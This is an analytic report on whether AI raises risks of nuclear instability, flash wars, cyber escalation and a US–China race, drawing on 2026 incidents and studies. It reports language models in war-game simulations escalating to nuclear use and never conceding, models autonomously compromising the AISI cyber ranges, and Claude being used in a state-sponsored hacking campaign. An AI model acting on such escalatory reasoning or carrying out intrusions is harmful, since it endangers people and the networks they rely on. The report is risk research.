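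Some details of the build-up also fit the other explanations better. The silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, as one would expect if those weapons were a major concern. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that flew around the world before releasing a manoeuvring glider. This could help a warhead get past missile defences, but it does nothing to hide a missile on the ground. The Pentagon also reported that China's warhead production slowed in 2024, when AI was improving rapidly. The slowdown is only weak evidence against a large role for AI, because production depends on many things besides fear, including supplies of plutonium.

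If AI had stopped improving in 2019, China would probably still have built most of these silos. Fear of AI is more likely to affect choices China has yet to make, such as whether to adopt launch on warning.

### Russia and the attack on its bombers

Russian fears of a disarming strike also predate the current concern about AI. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as a response to American missile defences. The nuclear doctrine he approved in 2020 lists missile defences, precision conventional weapons and attack drones, but not AI, among the dangers that Russia's deterrent should counter. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, judged that Russia, China and the United States were all likely to explore nuclear uses of AI. This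 is evidence that Russia is interested in the technology, but it does not show that Russia fears an enemy will use AI to find its missiles.

Russia has, however, suffered a real attack on part of its nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched more than 100 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. The drones struck long-range bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but which Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten.

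AI played a small part in the attack, which depended mainly on smuggling, planning and surprise. The bombers stood in the open at known bases, so Ukraine didn't need AI to find them. Human pilots controlled the drones remotely, though the SBU said some drones switched to AI to follow a planned route when they lost their signal. This may have helped a few drones hit targets they would otherwise have missed.

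Russia's loss of bombers is still useful evidence about escalation. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical military sites if the damage would undermine the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. But its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, which matter far more for retaliation, were intact, so the episode can't show what Russian leaders would do if they feared losing those as well.

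### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement.

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to further communication measures in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with a meeting planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

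Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military use.

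On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the pledge on military AI would work.

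Even a clear and binding pledge to keep a human in control would not address much of what the Chinese researchers fear. It would forbid letting a machine start a nuclear war by itself, but they worry about Americans using AI to find missiles and act faster. A president could approve an AI-generated target list in 90 seconds without breaking the pledge.

The scope of "human control" is also hard to define. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many sensors and networks outside the US nuclear command network feed into it. AI in any of these could influence what a president believes about an attack.

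Limits on the weapons and sensors that threaten China's missiles would address the fear more directly, but they would require arms control talks. China has long resisted such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). After an earlier summit in May 2026, Trump reported a "very positive response" on nuclear weapons. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in a statement about the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

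## War games, simulations and wartime incidents on the speed of military decisions

A country that fears losing its missiles wants to decide quickly, and the 2019 article's example of military autonomy applies the same pressure to ordinary weapons. Bob Work expected that the United States might accept the risks of autonomous weapons if rivals operating "at machine speed" gained an advantage first. His prediction concerns what armed forces will choose to use, whereas a flash war could follow once both sides have chosen autonomous weapons.

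The flash crash behind the name took place on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. As prices fell, automated programs rapidly traded futures contracts with one another, and futures stopped falling only after an exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. In a crisis between two armed forces, no equivalent body could impose such a pause.

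### How speed could squeeze out human judgement

The process starts with a faster weapon or a faster way of choosing targets. Suppose a warship can detect a low-flying missile 30 km away. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has 100 seconds to decide whether the threat is real. If it travels at 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, the crew has less than 18 seconds. A crew that can't check the threat in that time must either let software fire on its own or accept a greater risk of being hit.

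Once one side has delegated the decision to machines, the other side's slower response puts it at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to delegate too. Each side's automatic response can then trigger the other's, and a sensor fault that a person might have caught could start an exchange of fire.

Some systems carry more of this risk than others. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, argued in 2020 that defenders against cyberattacks will have to let machines respond alone, because waiting for a person takes too long. It was less worried about missile defences, which mostly shoot at incoming weapons and can let a person step in. Offensive systems that act at machine speed could be more dangerous than missile defences.

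Human judgement can also weaken without any formal delegation. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes automated self-defence, in which a machine could in effect start a conflict, from decision support, in which it advises the person who decides. People tend to trust and follow what a computer tells them, which is known as automation bias, so a commander with full authority to reject a recommendation may still approve it almost automatically.

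### RAND's game with human players

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the war game, the United States and Japan held a large naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing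 the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans couldn't tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that destroying unmanned craft was low-risk. Human players decided to sink the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, so this was not strictly a flash war.

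RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew. In this game, the United States and Japan fought roughly this way, while China relied more on AI for decisions and had more people at risk. China's approach was riskier but gave it the initiative, so a military that drew its lessons from the game might delegate more decisions to AI. The game was exploratory, though, and different players might have acted differently.

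### Language models as national leaders

More recent experiments have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model played all eight countries in each simulation. Each turn, it could pick from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in all.

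None of the five models de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns, even in the scenario that began without an attack. In that scenario GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare in all but one model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 they made up at most about 0.2% of actions. They made up about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now long out of date, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed enough that one model's results can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

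Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

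The simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
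|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, when the simulation raised its already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini did so once, deliberately. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something or surrendering, even when it was losing.

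The result closest to Work's concern comes from the games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%, partly because opponents had learned to expect restraint. But the deadline was only a known final turn, after which a losing side had no chance to recover. GPT-5.2 didn't have less time to think, and it never had to choose between checking a warning and responding in time, so the result is better evidence about desperation than about speed. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

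### Why other tests gave different results

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI played both sides of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, expected to see similar escalation. The players avoided war, both before and after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

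League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players started without assigned goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Nobody yet knows which difference mattered. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs with one model could separate the effects of the two.

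*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that used single questions instead of games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added pressure in some versions, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

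Part of the contrast with Payne's 95% is a matter of counting. A game in Payne's simulation lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made roughly 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the probability of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

An overall chance of 95% would require a chance of about 9% per choice. Choices in a real game aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a small risk in each decision can become a large one over a long crisis. The remaining gap probably reflects differences in the models and the situations they faced.

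The models in the larger test were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Yet *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models were especially aggressive when playing the United States. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

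### From simulated leaders to real ones

None of these experiments shows what a president would do. Payne suggests that fear may be one reason people have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and a model trained on accounts of Hiroshima still has no family or city to lose. Rivera and colleagues say that human players in comparable games tend to be more cautious. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they can't tell whether a 43% agreement rate is worse than a panel of generals would achieve.

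Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a thousand runs of one model give a precise measure of that model, including any bias it has. League and Dawson also found that their AI players sometimes reproduced historical events instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about advice. They suggest that if a staff officer asks a model for options in a crisis, the answer could depend on the wording, the country and chance. That matters more if the officer doesn't check the answer. The defence news site Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called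 "cognitive surrender".

The evidence about speed itself is limited. Apart from RAND's game, these experiments measured what models choose, not whether faster systems leave people too little time to stop a mistake. Recent wars are a better source of evidence on that question.

### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The best-known figures on the speed of AI targeting come from Israel's war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that one system had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, up from about 50 a year previously. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and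 described the system as a database that helps analysts.

If the officers' account is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 6,000 hours. This is strong evidence that faster target selection can reduce human checking to a formality. But Hamas had no comparable system, so Israeli commanders could have insisted on slower reviews without falling behind an automated enemy. The case therefore doesn't fit Work's explanation for why armed forces would delegate.

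The war in Ukraine fits the example better. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives each a reason to let software guide a drone when the signal fails. Some of the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian bombers in 2025 reportedly switched to software guidance when they lost their signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that year that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the gain is that large, an army that refused to let software control the last part of the flight would be at a serious disadvantage. However, the pressure comes mainly from jamming rather than from an enemy that decides at machine speed, and a person usually still picks the target.

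The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. Desmarais (2026) cites media reports that American forces used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran, before a dispute with the company led the Pentagon to cancel its contract. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system that speeds up war, so it is hard to know how much of any increase in speed came from Claude. American military leaders have repeatedly said that people will still make the final decision on a strike, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site, but AI's role in the steps before that decision is still changing.

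Work's expectation about American policy has partly come true. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. Officials argue that AI allows faster decisions in battle and that the country must not be behind if it has to fight China. The US government has spent billions on military and intelligence uses of AI, including weapons that could work with less human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth also wants a new command for autonomous warfare, though Defense One reports that its funding is in doubt.

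Robert Work had imagined the United States responding to a rival that had already gained an advantage, but officials now describe a fear that a rival might gain one. The incentive to delegate decisions is therefore stronger than the 2019 example suggested, since armed forces may do so before anyone has shown that it wins wars.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, US intelligence wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

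CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* summarises its report in detail. The military immediately planned to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation before the boarding, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

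CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Other articles, such as *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), repeat CNN's account, so they don't confirm it independently.

In this report's terms, the incident was an accident with a person in charge, because people requested the analysis, passed it on, planned the operation and stopped it. It was not a flash war, since only one side used AI, the chatbot controlled no weapons, and no Chinese system reacted to what the Americans did.

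The incident does support an earlier part of the argument, because forces began to move before anyone had properly checked the report. This also had structural causes. The Pentagon was pressing its staff to use AI widely, and US officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. An interception based on the false report would have complied with Trump and Xi's November pledge to keep a human involved in major military operations.

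People have produced false intelligence about Chinese cargo without AI, however. In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and diplomats had time to arrange an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. A chatbot could make such mistakes more frequent by letting one analyst produce convincing reports on many more ships, but a single case can't show that it has.

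The claim that the error almost started a war is also one anonymous person's judgement. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. Boarding a Chinese ship by force during a war in the region would have been dangerous, but China might have responded with a protest instead of an attack.

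### Escalation between automated systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case in which automated systems on two sides escalated a conflict by reacting to each other. In January, Erskine and Miller still described this as a future possibility. They mentioned autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles that interact unpredictably, and automated responses to cyberattacks.

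Largely automated weapons had fired on the wrong targets long before the 2019 article. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Both accidents involved only coalition forces, and no automated weapons fired back.

The absence of a flash war so far is only weak evidence against the idea. Governments may keep exchanges between automated cyber defences secret. Gaza and Ukraine were also poor tests because the two sides were already fighting, so a machine had little opportunity to start a war. The danger would be greatest in a tense standoff between forces that both allow machines to fire without human approval, and few armed forces are known to allow this for offensive weapons.

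## Tests of AI hacking and the balance between attack and defence

Governments break into each other's computers in peacetime, so the 2019 article's cyber example can be tested without a war or a military standoff. The example combines a technical claim, that AI helps attackers more than defenders, with a political claim, that states respond by breaking in earlier and escalating faster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the pressure on states "already-significant", so AI would add to an existing problem.

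### How the cybersecurity dilemma works

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the White House on AI, described the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name. A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's power grid in wartime usually has to break in beforehand, because its hackers may need months to get in and learn how the grid works. A government that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break into a rival's networks, since that may be the best way to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the aim is attack or defence, because access that allows spying often allows sabotage too.

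AI that made attacks easier would not necessarily make states break into computer systems earlier. If it cut preparation from months to days, a government could wait for a crisis before breaking in, though this would make the crisis more dangerous. If AI also helped defenders fix vulnerabilities quickly, however, a way in that worked today might be gone by the time a government needed it, which would favour breaking in early and keeping access.

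### The Zero Energy tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

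AISI then spent five months preparing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It follows many recommended security practices, and AISI didn't plant a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed.

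| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage them about 5% of the time. But the record in April, on an easier network, was only three successes in ten attempts.

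Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar result in separate tests, which gave the models 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### What a network without defenders can show

Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks some suspicious activity, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the lack of a team among several limits that AISI acknowledged. AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to keep the models from hacking, along with some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation.

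The missing defenders matter because the models could experiment for hours without anyone throwing them out. Suppose an attack requires 30 actions that a security team might notice, and the team has an independent 5% chance of noticing each one and ending the attack. The attacker would then get through with a probability of

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

An attacker that had succeeded in every run would succeed in only about one in five. If a full attempt costs \$168, each success would still cost at most about \$780. With a 10% chance of detection per action, only about 4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost up to \$4,000. Defenders could therefore defeat most attempts and still leave hacking cheap for an attacker who has many possible targets. An attacker who wants one particular network is worse off, because a failed attempt alerts its owner.

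A setup mistake also gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The results are good evidence that the models can take over a network from that position, but weaker evidence that they could have gained that access unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time, so the mistake alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

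The effects of other differences from real life are harder to judge. The simulated network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that many companies have. Cloud services might have stopped the models, while old equipment might have helped them. AISI also thought the models could do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering them.

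Nobody used AI to defend Zero Energy, so the test measured how good AI is at attacking, not whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

### AI for finding and fixing flaws

The clearest measurement on the defenders' side comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), most AI-written reports of security flaws were a nuisance to software projects only a few months before its success with AI. False reports took almost no effort to produce, but engineers had to spend time checking them.

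In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. AI found 271 of them, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), and 180 of those were serious enough that just visiting a malicious website could expose a user to attack. The 271 flaws are more than twelve times the 2025 average. The other 152 are about seven times that average, which suggests that Mozilla also searched harder, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

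Other software makers are fixing far more flaws too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI says that in two weeks its staff used various AI models to find several real problems in a test version of its own research platform, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

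Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. It proves mathematically that the program has a certain property for every input of a given kind, and a computer checks the proof. It used to be too slow for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

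The proofs cover 239 points at which test programs feed data into the libraries. They establish that the programs won't crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of chip and Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). That removes a common and dangerous class of flaw from the code the proofs cover. But the proofs don't show that a larger program uses the library safely, and they can't stop an intruder who has a valid password. AI models used exposed passwords and similar credentials, among other methods, to get into real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

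### Why gains for both sides leave the balance open

David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders will for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because either it gets in or it doesn't, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. A defender's AI works on systems that people are using. If it installs a faulty update or blocks the wrong connection, it can shut down the business it is meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step.

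Chismon's argument is strong for organisations that run networks, but weaker for companies that write software. A developer can test a fix before releasing it, and a proof checker gives a clear result. AI may therefore help software makers about as much as it helps attackers, while the hospitals and councils that use their software fall behind.

A software maker's fixes help users more the faster they install them. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published fix, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix remains exposed. If an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 10 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 20 days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to 10 days, but if it cuts only the attackers' time, to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. A large increase in fixes could also slow installation, because staff would have more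 of them to test.

Some systems never get the fix. According to Geller (2026), AI has found widespread flaws in internet-connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could. Owners of such devices often can't or don't update them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses in British organisations that AI can now uncover.

The cost of each attack is also very different from the cost of defending each system. An attacker who tried 1,000 organisations at \$168 each would spend \$168,000. If 2% of them had a usable weakness, the attacker would get into 20, at \$8,400 each. If all 1,000 organisations spent an extra \$10,000 each on faster patching, they would spend \$10 million in total, about 60 times as much as the attacker. Apart from the \$168, these figures are invented, and they assume that a real attempt costs no more than the simulated one. Automatic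 updates can reverse the comparison. Mozilla, for example, pays once to fix a flaw and protects everyone whose browser updates itself.

Attacks are likely to get cheaper still. Giving a model 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to attack one of AISI's ranges cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. DeepSeek's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so its maker can't cut off a criminal who uses it. However, the \$1.19 pays for an attempt that may fail, and the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

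Attack statistics would test the balance more directly, but so far they are limited. In early November 2026, officials were still seeing record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Part of that rise may come from attackers who would have struck anyway but switched to AI. The NCSC added that none of the attacks that used AI exploited new weaknesses, which supports the view that slow patching and neglected systems currently matter more than AI's ability to find unknown flaws.

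The technical half of the 2019 claim therefore looks plausible for poorly maintained systems, at least for the next few years. For well-maintained software that updates itself, AI could eventually favour the defender, because fewer old flaws remain as developers fix them.

### Whether states have changed their behaviour

There appears to be no public evidence that AI has led any government to enter a rival's networks earlier or escalate a crisis faster. The closest official assessment is NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It covers hostile actors in general, and greater speed doesn't show that states are breaking in sooner.

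States were already breaking into foreign networks early, without much help from AI. In 2018 the US military adopted a policy of "defending forward", which includes acting inside foreign networks to stop attacks at their source. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered US energy, water and transport networks, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. The hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, so they got in around the time of the Lawfare article or before. The cybersecurity dilemma predicts this behaviour, but today's language models can't have caused it.

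In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. The case shows that AI can let a state spy on more targets with fewer people. It doesn't show that China would have waited without AI, or that the victims' governments saw the spying as preparation for war.

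Senior officials in several governments also fear AI hacking. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months, and China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns. Like fear of nuclear missiles, this fear could change how governments behave whether or not it is justified. The responses visible so far are mostly defensive. Britain, for example, is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

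Even if AI leads to more intrusions, they may not cause escalation. In June 2019, a cyberattack seems to have replaced a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes, and the US military reportedly launched a cyberattack on Iranian systems.

The lack of evidence about state behaviour is only weakly reassuring, because governments hide their intrusions and victims can take years to find them. If AI led a state to hack into a rival's power grid in 2026, the public might not learn of it until the 2030s.

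## Policy documents and speeches on a US–China AI race

Governments publish AI strategies and give speeches about them, so there is a long public record on the AI race that Dafoe feared. This record is easy to misread, because a politician who talks of a race may just want more money or fewer rules. Governments may describe AI as a race without acting as if they were in one, and even if they do act that way, safety may not suffer.

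### Early warnings

Dafoe warned in 2018 that a race could lead competitors to sacrifice safety. He thought it might be most dangerous if the leader were only slightly ahead, but left this as a question for researchers. He also asked what could set off a race, giving the example of a new "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

Talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if there is no race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and a real race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), published two months after the Lawfare article, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was mistaken and created new risks.

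A simple calculation shows how the narrative could matter. Suppose extra safety tests would lower a country's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, and the chance of a disaster by 5 points. A government that considered only these two dangers would skip the tests if

0.20 × cost of coming second > 0.05 × cost of a disaster

A country would skip the tests if it thought coming second was more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. The figures are invented, but leaders who believe that the winner will dominate the world might well think coming second is that bad. Leaders who compare AI to electricity would see little harm in getting AI a few months late. If both countries ran the tests, neither would lose much ground, so both would have good reason to run them.

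The belief that the winner takes everything also makes racing more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers. A country about to lose would have a reason to attack before its rival finished.

### What governments said and did

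In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition, but also called for laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing safety. Xi Jinping was blunter in October 2018, when he told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

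The US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in March 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted measures including a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. But it also wanted both countries to pledge that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

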